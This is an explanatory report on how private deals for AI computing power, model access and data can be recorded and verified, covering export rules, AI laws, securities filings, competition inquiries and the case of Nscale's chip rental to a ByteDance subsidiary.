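# Monitoring and Verifying Private Deals for AI Computing Power, Model Access and Data

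## What private AI deals are and who can see them

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) rarely own everything they need. They rent computing power from data center operators, pay to use models that other companies have trained, and acquire text, records and other data to train on. Ordinary commercial contracts govern most of these purchases, and public authorities keep no record of those contracts. A private deal is one of these unrecorded contracts between two parties for computing power, model access or data.

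Such deals are not necessarily improper. Companies keep contracts confidential to protect their prices and plans, as they do in other trades. Governments have taken an interest partly because they want to oversee the most capable models and partly because they want to enforce export controls. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) observes that oversight often depends on what AI companies report about themselves, and that these companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but for some years Chinese companies could apparently rent time on those chips in data centers outside China. In the same period, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top ten importers of such chips (National Law Review, 2026). Trade figures like these do not show who uses the chips after they arrive.

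On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered executive agencies to use "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI, and agencies need not reword earlier regulations, so both terms now appear in US law. That November, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, announced a rule on "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", meaning AI chips and servers (BIS, 2026).

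### Compute, model access and data

Compute is the computing power of AI chips. The smallest customers rent a server with perhaps eight chips from a compute provider (a company that rents out AI chips in a data center) and pay by the hour until they switch it off. Companies that train large models need more certainty, so they reserve a cluster (hundreds or thousands of chips in linked servers) for their own use over months or years. They usually have to pay whether or not they use the chips. The largest customers rent a whole data center, sometimes before it is built. Some compute providers are general cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, while others, called neoclouds, specialise in renting out AI chips.

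Deals for computing power are harder to compare because the unit changes with their size: small deals are measured in chip-hours, larger ones in chips, and the largest in megawatts of electrical power. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server, network and cooling, so a 10-megawatt contract would power roughly 7,000 of them. The same contract would power a different number of newer chips, each with a different performance.

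A company that trains its models in its own data centers makes no deal, so a list of contracts would miss this in-house computing. Heim and colleagues wanted their oversight scheme to cover it too, so that a large technology company could not escape oversight by declining to call itself a customer.

Model access is the use of a model that someone else has trained. Most buyers open an account for an application programming interface (API), through which their software sends queries to the developer's servers and receives answers. Some buy the same access through a cloud company's marketplace, which offers models from several developers. The cloud company then bills the customer, and its terms with the developer determine whether the developer learns the customer's name. A few buyers license a copy of the weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model. They run this copy on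 hardware they choose, and the developer can't see how it is used unless the contract requires the buyer to report it. The US government added an export control on model weights to its regulations as part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It removed that control in November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes.

Compute deals differ from model access deals in who chooses the software. Heim and colleagues count a company as a compute provider only if its customers can decide fairly freely what the hardware does, which excludes services that offer a ready-made model. But a customer can easily rent eight chips and load a freely downloadable model onto them. It then gets much the same service as an API customer, under a contract that need not mention a model.

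Data deals are the most varied. A publisher may license its archive to a developer, an app's owner may hand over records of what users typed or clicked, or a company may buy or collect one model's answers to train another. This last practice is called distillation if the first model is the more capable. Data deals involve no transfer of chips and no metered usage. Unlike compute, data remains with the seller after the sale, and the buyer can copy it without dealing with the seller again.

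A single relationship can cover more than one of these goods. Amazon, for instance, supplies computing power to the AI developer Anthropic and sells its cloud customers access to Anthropic's models.

### Operations, workloads and chip performance

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation on two numbers, typically a multiplication or an addition. A job's total FLOP measures how much computing it used, much as kilowatt-hours measure electricity use.

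A workload is the job a chip runs, and for AI chips it is mostly either training or inference. Training sets a model's weights by running large amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusting them. Inference is running the finished model to answer users' queries. A large training run occupies many chips together for weeks or months, whereas inference continues for as long as the model has users.

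US export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. The H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. National Law Review lists a TPP of 36,000 for Nvidia's later B200 and 54,000 for its B300. The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their TPPs, so 1,000 H100s have an aggregate TPP of 15.8 million, about the same as 440 B200s.

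TPP is a rating based on the manufacturer's own performance claims. It describes what chips could do, even if they stand idle. Calculating the FLOP of an actual job also requires knowing how long the chips ran, at what numerical precision and how close to their peak. A thousand H100s running at their peak for 30 days at 16-bit precision would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Real training runs lose much of that to waiting and communication between chips; at 40 percent of the peak, the total would be about 10²⁴. People who agree on the size of a cluster could therefore still disagree widely about the model trained on it.

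### Existence, parties, quantity and use

To check a private deal, an outsider has to settle four questions.

- Existence: is there a deal at all?
- Parties: who are the supplier and the customer, and who is the beneficial owner, meaning the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the customer?
- Quantity: how much did the supplier actually deliver?
- Use: what did the customer do with it?

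Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. A press report may establish that a neocloud has sold a large cluster without naming the buyer. A contract may name both companies correctly, but the customer may be a subsidiary of a third. Quantity is also hard to establish, because a customer may take less than it reserved in the contract, or divide its purchases among several suppliers so that each sees only a part. The question about use depends on what was sold. For compute, it is mainly whether the customer trained a model or ran one, and how large the model was. For model access, it is mainly whether the customer wanted the answers themselves or was collecting them for distillation. For data, it is mainly whether the buyer trained a model on it and complied with the licence in doing so.

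### One contract along the supply chain

Suppose an AI developer gets 1,000 H100s for six months through a reseller, a company that buys compute and sells it on. At least six companies are involved in supplying them.

Nvidia, the chipmaker, knows how many chips it shipped, how well they perform and which server maker or distributor took them. It knows what happens to them later only if its buyers report it. The server maker mounts the chips, eight to a server, and ships 125 servers. It has the delivery address and the name of the company that ordered them, but traditionally it had little reason to ask who would rent the machines. It now has a reason for some foreign sales because of the remote access rule, a US export regulation in force since 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Under the rule, exporters are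 expected to obtain evidence of how a foreign data center screens its own customers.

The servers are housed in a building whose owner may be only a landlord that provides floor space, power and cooling to the compute provider. The landlord knows its tenant and can read the electricity meter. A steady draw near the maximum suggests that the chips are busy, but it does not show who is using them.

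The compute provider runs the machines and has fuller records than the other five companies. It needs them for billing, managing its hardware and showing that it delivered the service it promised. Heim and colleagues argue that billing information and basic technical data on the hardware would likely be enough to distinguish large-scale training from large-scale inference and to estimate how many operations a workload used. They add that a provider who cannot see the customer's code and data directly cannot establish what material a model was learning from, or whether the developer ran a particular safety evaluation. Their conclusions are based on an assessment of technical feasibility rather than a field trial, and they list resistance to deliberate evasion among the problems still to be solved.

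In this example, the compute provider's records show the reseller's name. The reseller knows who its customer is, or at least who pays, but it may see only as much of the hardware as the provider's software shows. That customer may be another reseller. The developer at the end of the chain knows what it ran but may not know whose building it ran in. To link a workload to a company, an investigator would need the provider's records of the activity, the reseller's records of the customer's name, and perhaps a company register in a third country to identify the owner behind that name.

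The chain is often shorter. Google designs its own AI chips, owns data centers, rents out computing power and trains models, so a customer who deals with it directly has one counterparty instead of five. Even then, the provider knows less than the customer about what runs on the chips, because renting them out does not entitle it to inspect the customer's work.

For a long time, American export law covered shipments of hardware but not remote use of it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's advice that a company renting out computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover the service. Selling the 125 servers could therefore require an export licence, but renting out the same servers a month later would give BIS nothing to record.

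### Register, statement, pre-clearance, transaction report and verification

In public debate, people often use the word "transparency" for several arrangements without distinguishing them. These arrangements differ in who produces the information, when, and which of the four questions it can be used to answer.

| Arrangement | What it is | When it operates | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
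| Register | A standing list, public or confidential, that an authority keeps and in which entries are compulsory | Continuously, if the parties update their entries | Existence; parties and quantity if the entry must include them |
| Statement | A disclosure that a company makes itself, such as a securities filing or a transparency report | When the company publishes it, usually after signing | Existence, and whatever else the company includes |
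| Pre-clearance | A duty to obtain permission, or to notify and wait | Before the deal takes effect | Parties, planned quantity, declared use |
| Transaction report | A record of a deal that a party sends to an authority | After signing or delivery | Existence and parties; quantity, as agreed or as delivered |
| Verification | A check of a claim against evidence from another source | During the supply or after it | Whichever question the claim concerns, including actual use |

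How useful a register is depends on what it lists. The European Union, for example, requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report figures on their power, data traffic and energy consumption, but these figures don't cover the data centers' customers.

The remote access rule applies both pre-clearance and transaction reports to the same goods, which makes the two easy to compare. A company that exports advanced AI chips to Malaysia generally needs a licence first. If the recipient is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States, the exporter may ship without a licence but must then file monthly reports. BIS can refuse a licence application, but it receives a monthly report only after the chips have left. The report does record what was shipped and where, which an application cannot do. Both documents cover the sale of the chips, and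 any later rental of their computing power is a separate transaction.

Heim and colleagues also distinguish between keeping records and reporting them. A compute provider may hold detailed information on its customers for years and give it to the authorities only in response to a warrant or another legal demand. The customer's deal is still private because no authority has a record of it, but an investigator who knows where to ask can reconstruct it. Know-your-customer checks, which require a supplier to establish who its customer is and who owns that customer, work the same way unless the law also requires the supplier to report the results.

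Verification demands more than either, because the provider, an inspector or an auditor has to check a claim against evidence. For example, they might examine the pattern of hardware use to check that a customer used its cluster to train several small models and not a single large one. The need is clearest after a pre-clearance, because the authority has approved only a plan. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January 2026 rule on exports of certain chips, requires the recipient to screen its remote users, some of whom will not yet be customers when BIS grants the licence. The remote access rule deals with later changes directly. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data center needs a new authorization if it begins to provide restricted access with chips it has already installed.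 If the operator does not apply for one, BIS depends on a supplier, a competitor or an investigator to notice the change.

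## What existing registers, company filings and competition inquiries record

Contracts for computing power usually go unrecorded because the laws that might cover them apply to other things. AI laws apply to models and the companies that develop them, securities law to companies that offer shares to the public, and merger law to changes of control. A compute contract is recorded only when it is relevant to one of these, and then often only in part.

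| Instrument | What triggers it | Who can read the result | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act notification | A model passes 10²⁵ FLOP of training, or its developer learns that it will | European Commission; the public gets a list of models | Use (training) and a minimum quantity |
| New York disclosure statement | A large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state | A state office; the public gets a list of developers | Who owns the developer |
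| California framework and transparency report | A developer is large enough, or releases a new frontier model | The public | None of the four questions directly |
| US securities filing | A company offers shares to the public, then reports regularly | The public, except for redacted parts | Existence, often the parties, and quantity in dollars |
| Federal Trade Commission study | The Commission orders companies to answer | Commission staff; the public gets a redacted report | Existence, parties and terms, for the companies ordered |
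| Merger review | One company gains control of another, or in Britain material influence over it | The merger authority; the public gets a decision without the confidential parts | Existence and parties of the deals reviewed |

### Laws on AI models and developers

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI models partly by the computing power used to train them. According to the European Commission, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, although the Commission describes this threshold as "currently under review". *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it. A developer that has planned a large training run may therefore have to notify the Commission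 before the run is finished.

The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative. It must publish an up-to-date list of these models while protecting trade secrets.

The Commission learns from a notification who developed a model and that its training took at least 10²⁵ operations. This is evidence of use and quantity, but Article 52 does not require the developer to name the owner of the chips, so a company that trained on its own hardware and one that rented from four neoclouds could send the same notification. The threshold applies to each model separately, so a developer that uses a large cluster for several smaller models, or only for inference, has nothing to notify. The Act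 also requires developers to document a model's training time and the computing it used, and the Commission can ask for that documentation. It could presumably ask for a compute contract too if it needed one to assess compliance, but it would first have to suspect that the contract mattered.

New York is setting up a register of developers under the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), the final version of which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Polk, the heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The registration section, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. From that date, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy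 or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with a new state office.

The statement covers the developer's business names, its main address and New York offices, three contacts and its owners. A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded developer, the threshold is 50 percent. Developers renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially. The office can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or false. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of the minimum revenue for a "large" developer.

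A register's usefulness can depend heavily on its threshold for naming owners. When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion in a company valued at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Both are among its main suppliers of computing power. Under New York's ownership rule, a private Anthropic would have had to name them as owners, so the office would at least have known about a financial tie between a developer and its suppliers. As a listed company, Anthropic doesn't have to name them because neither owns half of it.

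The section does not mention suppliers or contracts, but the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office has power to make rules. The office might therefore be able to require developers to list their compute providers in the statement without a new statute, although developers could object that the legislature wanted a register of companies and their owners, not purchases.

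California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies on developers' own statements. Large developers must publish transparency reports on their models and a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which they must update annually, according to JD Supra. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which oversees the process according to Jones Walker, receives reports of critical safety incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks and transparency reports under the two states' laws as identical. In New York, an incident report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. A developer could complete such a report without mentioning whose computers the model ran on.

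Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits of developers, which are closer to verification than to registration. An auditor might ask for a compute contract to check something else, such as who had access to a model's weights. The contract would then become audit evidence, but no authority would have a register to record it in.

### What companies must file when they sell shares to the public

American securities law has put more compute contracts on the public record than any AI law, although its purpose is to inform investors. A company comes under the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if it offers shares to the public, lists them on an exchange, or has more than $10 million in assets and, generally, at least 2,000 shareholders. A developer that raises billions from a few investors can therefore stay outside the rules, however large its contracts are.

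The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 229.601 (Item 601) Exhibits* (2023) requires reporting companies to attach some of their contracts to their filings. According to Cravath's summary, the requirement covers material contracts made outside the ordinary course of business, where "material" means roughly that a reasonable investor would consider them important. AI developers buy compute and neoclouds sell it in the ordinary course of business, so they don't have to file these contracts unless an exception applies. The main exception is for contracts on which a company substantially depends, such as an agreement to sell most of its output to one customer or to buy most of its supplies from one seller. A neocloud with two or three giant customers may therefore have to file its contracts with them, while one with fifty medium-sized customers may not have to file any.

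If one customer provides at least 10 percent of a company's revenue, a separate accounting rule requires the company to disclose this and the amount, but not the customer's name. SEC rules may require the company to explain its dependence on a particular customer if investors need that information to understand the business.

CoreWeave, a neocloud listed on the Nasdaq, has filed contracts with and without the customer's name. Its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI names the customer as OpenAI OpCo, LLC, and gives its San Francisco address. OpenAI's shares are not listed, so the public can read this contract only because CoreWeave has to file it. Boardroom Alpha has a copy of another CoreWeave exhibit, which refers to an order form for reserved computing. CoreWeave blacked out the customer's name and the date of the order, so readers can tell that a deal exists but not who is buying.

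The customer named in a contract may not be the only buyer. Under CoreWeave's master agreement with Meta, separate order forms specify the services, and any Meta affiliate can sign one. An affiliate that signs is bound by the agreement "as if it were an original party". The master agreement alone shows the general terms, but not how many chips Meta ordered or which of its companies ordered them.

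Listed companies also announce deals when they want investors to know of them. In September 2025, CoreWeave (2025) announced a further contract with OpenAI worth up to $6.5 billion. Earlier contracts were worth up to $11.9 billion and $4 billion, bringing the total to about $22.4 billion. CoreWeave said OpenAI would use the new capacity to train its most advanced models. The announcement shows that the deal exists and identifies the parties and intended use, but the only quantity it gives is a maximum dollar value, and the stated use is a supplier's description of its customer's plans.

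### What companies may leave out

Companies used to ask the SEC's permission before withholding part of an exhibit. Since 2019 they have been able to redact without asking first, as long as they mark each omission with brackets and note the omissions in the exhibit index and on the exhibit's first page. At first they also had to expect that publication would harm them competitively, but the SEC dropped that condition in November 2020, as Troutman Pepper's *SEC Eliminates “Competitive Harm” Requirement for Confidential Treatment of Material Contracts* (2020) explains. A company may now redact information that is not material and that it customarily and actually treats as private.

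Price and quantity often pass this test. An investor may need to know that a neocloud has committed $10 billion of capacity to one customer, but doesn't need the price per chip. An official estimating the size of a cluster does need that price, because dividing the contract's value by it gives the number of chips.

SEC staff can see more of a contract than the public can. According to Skadden (2024), they may ask for the unredacted exhibit and challenge the company's reasons for withholding parts of it. The law firm advises companies to ask the SEC to keep whatever they hand over confidential and to return or destroy it afterwards. An SEC lawyer may therefore read the number of chips in a contract without the agency keeping a copy. The SEC also has no particular reason to compare that number with those in other companies' contracts.

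### Anthropic's filing of October 2026

Anthropic's stock market listing put many compute deals on the public record at the same time. The company confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026). Outsiders could not read the filing until the public version appeared on 26 October, nearly five months later.

One of the deals had come out earlier because the supplier, SpaceX, was also going public. On 20 May, SpaceX disclosed in its registration papers that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in total, as reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Either company could end the contract with 90 days' notice. The May figure was out of date by October, when Anthropic's filing put its arrangements with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, at up to $120.5 billion,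 with payments of about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* also lists the filing's figures for other suppliers. They include at least $110 billion for Amazon, at least $114.5 billion for Google, about $161.2 billion in rent for equipment from Broadcom, and at least $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Among the neoclouds, the figures are up to $44.6 billion for Nscale and about $41.3 billion for Lambda. Anthropic also expects its supply agreement with the chipmaker AMD to exceed $20 billion. Some of these figures are minimums that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity, while others are ceilings that it may never reach. Either side can leave the SpaceXAI contracts on 90 days' notice after early 2027.

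The totals depend on how people combine such figures. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives at least $475 billion for cloud computing, and up to $750 billion including chip leases. Tom's Hardware gives $782 billion to $807 billion for the deals named in the filing, and notes that the filing mentions others without describing them. Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November. According to The Tech Portal, the new version put its total commitments at about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. These totals do not necessarily contradict each other, but none can be converted into a number of chips.

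The contracts are harder to find than the amounts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) inventories the 33 exhibits and lists five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google and one chip lease, but no cloud services agreement with Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale or Lambda. The exemption for ordinary business is a likely reason. Anthropic redacted parts of the agreements it did file, including the price per pod (a large group of linked chips), the units of capacity that release Amazon's funding, and the revenue targets tied to Google's funding.

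The Broadcom exhibit also shows that an Anthropic subsidiary leases the equipment, and that Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of its fees in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt rather than paying out. An investigator who relied on bank transfers would therefore underestimate how much equipment the subsidiary had leased.

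Anthropic's filing gives some information about how the company uses its computing power, but only company-wide. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic manages its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides that resource. A reader therefore cannot tell whether, for example, the chips rented from Lambda trained a model or answered customers' queries.

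OpenAI has no comparable public filing. It too has confidentially submitted a draft to the SEC, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it will not list in 2026. Until it files publicly, outsiders have to reconstruct its purchases from the disclosures of suppliers such as CoreWeave.

### The Federal Trade Commission's study of cloud partnerships

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has obtained AI contracts from companies that had no duty to publish them. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act allows it to order companies to answer questions and hand over documents for a study, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The study covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the separate partnerships Amazon and Google each had with Anthropic.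 The FTC put the cloud companies' total investment in these partnerships at more than $20 billion.

A year later the FTC published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report with confidential passages removed. The staff found that the cloud companies had acquired shares in the developers' equity and revenue, along with consultation rights, certain control rights and some exclusivity. Some developers also had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud services. In these partnerships the financing and the compute purchase were part of the same deal, so a record of the investment alone would have omitted what the developer had to buy in return.

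The FTC warned in its press release that such partnerships might affect other companies' access to computing resources and engineers. The staff reached no view on whether anyone had broken the law. Troutman Pepper (2025) says the report revealed previously non-public details, but considers its significance uncertain because the FTC's priorities shifted under the Trump administration. In *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025), Squire Patton Boggs is more inclined to treat the report as a guide to later enforcement, partly because members of the incoming majority issued statements alongside it.

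The study had two limits as a record of deals. The FTC had to know whom to ask, and it chose five companies whose partnerships were already public. It also collected the contracts for a particular inquiry and did not require the companies to report later ones. The study examined three partnerships, which do not include Anthropic's later purchases from Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda.

The FTC inquiry that became public in September 2026 is separate from the agency's partnership study and concerns possible harm to consumers, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the agency opened the inquiry earlier that year and that it covers METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. An FTC spokesperson confirmed an investigation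 on 30 September.

Curi (2026) first reported, in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, that the FTC sent civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, to Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-October. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the agency wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency also wants marketing materials and is expected to send demands to other AI companies later. None of these accounts mentions compute contracts. The inquiry is not a survey of such deals, though investigators might come across one if, for example, they had to establish whose servers a model was running on during an incident.

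### Why a compute contract needs no merger notice

Merger control is one of the few areas in which companies routinely show private agreements to an authority before carrying them out, but it applies only to acquisitions. EU rules cover lasting changes of control over a business, and US law generally requires a notice when a company buys shares or assets above a certain value. A customer that rents chips acquires no votes in the compute provider and no part of its business, and the provider acquires a right to be paid. Even a very expensive rental contract can therefore take effect without a merger authority knowing about it.

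British law reaches further. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, which may fall well short of control. It looked at several AI partnerships in 2024 and 2025:

- Microsoft and the French developer Mistral had combined a small investment with a computing agreement. The CMA found that this did not qualify for review.
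- Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify because Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined share of UK supply were too small.
- Alphabet had not gained material influence over Anthropic, so that partnership fell outside the CMA's powers as well.
- Microsoft had influenced OpenAI's policy since 2019, in the CMA's view, but had not moved from influence to control. The CMA closed that case in March 2025.
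- Microsoft had hired most of the staff of the developer Inflection and licensed its technology. The CMA treated this as a merger and cleared it.

A compute contract can in principle contribute to a supplier's influence over a developer that cannot get enough chips elsewhere. But all five cases also involved an investment or a transfer of staff and technology that had drawn press attention. Notification is voluntary in Britain, so the CMA often has to find out about a deal itself before it can decide whether it has the power to review it. It would have little reason to look into a plain lease between unrelated companies.

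### A test case: 5,000 chips for one year

Suppose a private American developer leases 5,000 H100s for a year from a private American compute provider. Neither company owns shares in the other. The chips are in the United States and draw about 7 megawatts. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the lease costs about $110 million.

If the developer trains one model at 16-bit precision and 40 percent of the chips' peak speed, the training run passes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 58 days and reaches about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of the year. If the developer places the model on the European market, it must notify the Commission, and this notification is the first official trace of the lease. The Commission learns the developer's name and roughly how much computing the model took, but not that the chips were rented or from whom. If the developer instead uses the year to train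 seven models of equal size, each stays below 10²⁵ FLOP and the developer does not have to notify the Commission on the basis of computing power.

The thresholds in New York and California are ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. At the same speed, the developer would need about 19 months to reach that threshold, so a one-year lease would be too short. At 8-bit precision and the same efficiency, it could reach it in just under ten months. It would still count as a large frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $500 million. If it did, New York's register would list its name and owners but not the lease. An earlier federal duty to report large computing clusters has lapsed.

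Neither company files the contract with the SEC, because neither is subject to its rules. Merger authorities don't review the deal, because it involves no acquisition. The FTC could demand the contract, but only after someone had drawn its attention to one of the companies. The lease therefore leaves no trace in any of these records unless the developer trains a model that Europe's rules cover, and even then the record describes the model rather than the lease.

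Little would change if the provider were a listed company. The customer would reach the 10 percent disclosure threshold only if the provider's annual revenue were $1.1 billion or less, and even then the provider could leave out the customer's name. A larger provider would probably include the lease in its total revenue without mentioning it separately.

Suppose instead that the provider is private when it signs the lease and goes public 18 months later. A newly listed company must file qualifying contracts from the previous two years, so the lease could appear in its exhibits if the business had substantially depended on it. The developer would have returned the chips six months before the listing.

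## How undisclosed computing deals come to light

A lease that appears in no official record still leaves evidence. The compute provider may borrow money to buy the chips, the data center needs cooling equipment, and people in several companies know about the contract. Journalists and researchers have pieced together such evidence mostly for Chinese companies' rentals of American chips outside China, because US export controls made those rentals politically important. They know much less about other leases, such as those between two American companies.

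### Nscale's contract with Spring

Nscale, a British neocloud, runs a data center at Glomfjord in northern Norway. In 2025 one of its customers was Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Spring's contract gave it access to 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips at Glomfjord, equivalent to about 5,200 H100s by total processing performance. The contract brought in about $24 million, or 73 percent, of Nscale's $33 million revenue that year. ByteDance could not import B200s into China, but renting them in Norway was legal, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*.

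ByteDance had been named long before, on 28 April 2025, when Bloomberg's *AI Startup Nscale Chases ByteDance Deal and $1.8 Billion in Debt* (2025) described a leaked offering document. In it, Nscale sought to raise about $2.7 billion based on a pending partnership with ByteDance. Data Centre Magazine's *Nscale Looks to Raise US$2.7bn to Build AI Infrastructure* put the potential contract at $2 billion. Nscale told Bloomberg that it did not comment on speculation. The leak was correct about the customer but may have been wrong about the size of the deal. Even spread over ten years, $2 billion would be $200 million a year, about eight times what Spring paid in 2025, although Spring may have had the chips for only part of that year.

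In 2026 Nscale filed a registration statement for a stock market listing in the United States. Spring's name appeared in a supporting document, a $105 million loan agreement with the Australian bank Macquarie, but the statement mentioned neither Spring nor ByteDance. The loan and $35 million in equity had helped Nscale buy the chips. Macquarie had reason to want to know who the customer was, because a borrower with one dominant customer can repay only if that customer keeps paying.

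Tom's Hardware reports that Nscale first drew on the loan a month before it closed a deal with Microsoft and Nvidia. Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025) dates the Nvidia partnership to mid-September 2025, so Nscale probably first drew on the loan around August. The agreement became publicly available more than a year later.

Because of Spring's connection with ByteDance, Macquarie, the lender, required Nscale to monitor how Spring used the chips. Nscale had to report any "compute anomalies or suspicious configurations" that might breach US export controls. It also had an outside firm investigate ByteDance and Spring to check that the deal was lawful. The lender had demanded these measures, a know-your-customer check and a form of verification of use, for its own protection. The reports went to Macquarie, so an export control official could see them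 only if one of the companies shared them or received a legal demand. The monitoring also relied on Nscale to look for anomalies in the work of a customer that supplied most of its revenue.

The revenue figure allows a rough check on quantity. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, 2,304 chips earn about $166,000 a day, so $24 million would pay for about 145 days, which would fit a start in August. At $2 per chip-hour, it would pay for 217 days, which would put the start in late May. An outsider who knows the revenue and the number of chips can't tell when the supply began without also knowing the price.

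Norwegian company records were little help. The local company, Nscale Glomfjord, prepared its annual accounts, *Årsregnskapet for regnskapsåret 2024* (2025), under the rules for small companies and adopted them on 19 December 2025, almost a year after the accounting year ended. In March 2026, Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* listed Glomfjord with 30 megawatts of capacity and plans for 60, but did not name a tenant.

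Nscale expects new contracts with companies such as Microsoft and Anthropic to reduce Spring's share of its revenue to below 20 percent, and that share should shrink further as Nscale signs more customers. If the share drops below 10 percent, the accounting rule on large customers will no longer cover Spring, even if Spring rents as many chips as before.

The loan agreement did not reveal all of Nscale's Chinese business either. On 1 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing internal documents and people familiar with them, reported undisclosed agreements covering at least 30 megawatts and worth about $3 billion. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance* reports that ByteDance also uses an Nscale data center in Iceland, and that Tencent, another Chinese technology company, has agreed to rent about 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300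 chips in Indonesia. Boursorama's *Nscale sous surveillance pour ses contrats avec Tencent et ByteDance* puts Tencent's share at nearly half of the Indonesian site's first 24 megawatts.

### Loans, tenders and customs records

Most of what lenders know never becomes public. In February 2026, Nscale (2026) announced a $1.4 billion loan backed by its chips and led by funds managed by PIMCO, Blue Owl and LuminArx. City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit* reports that the money would pay for systems linked to customer contracts Nscale had already signed. The lenders could presumably read those contracts. Outsiders can read a private loan agreement only if the borrower has to file it, and even then the borrower may redact parts, as CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) illustrates. Readers could find Spring in Nscale's own exhibit only because Nscale left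 one name unredacted.

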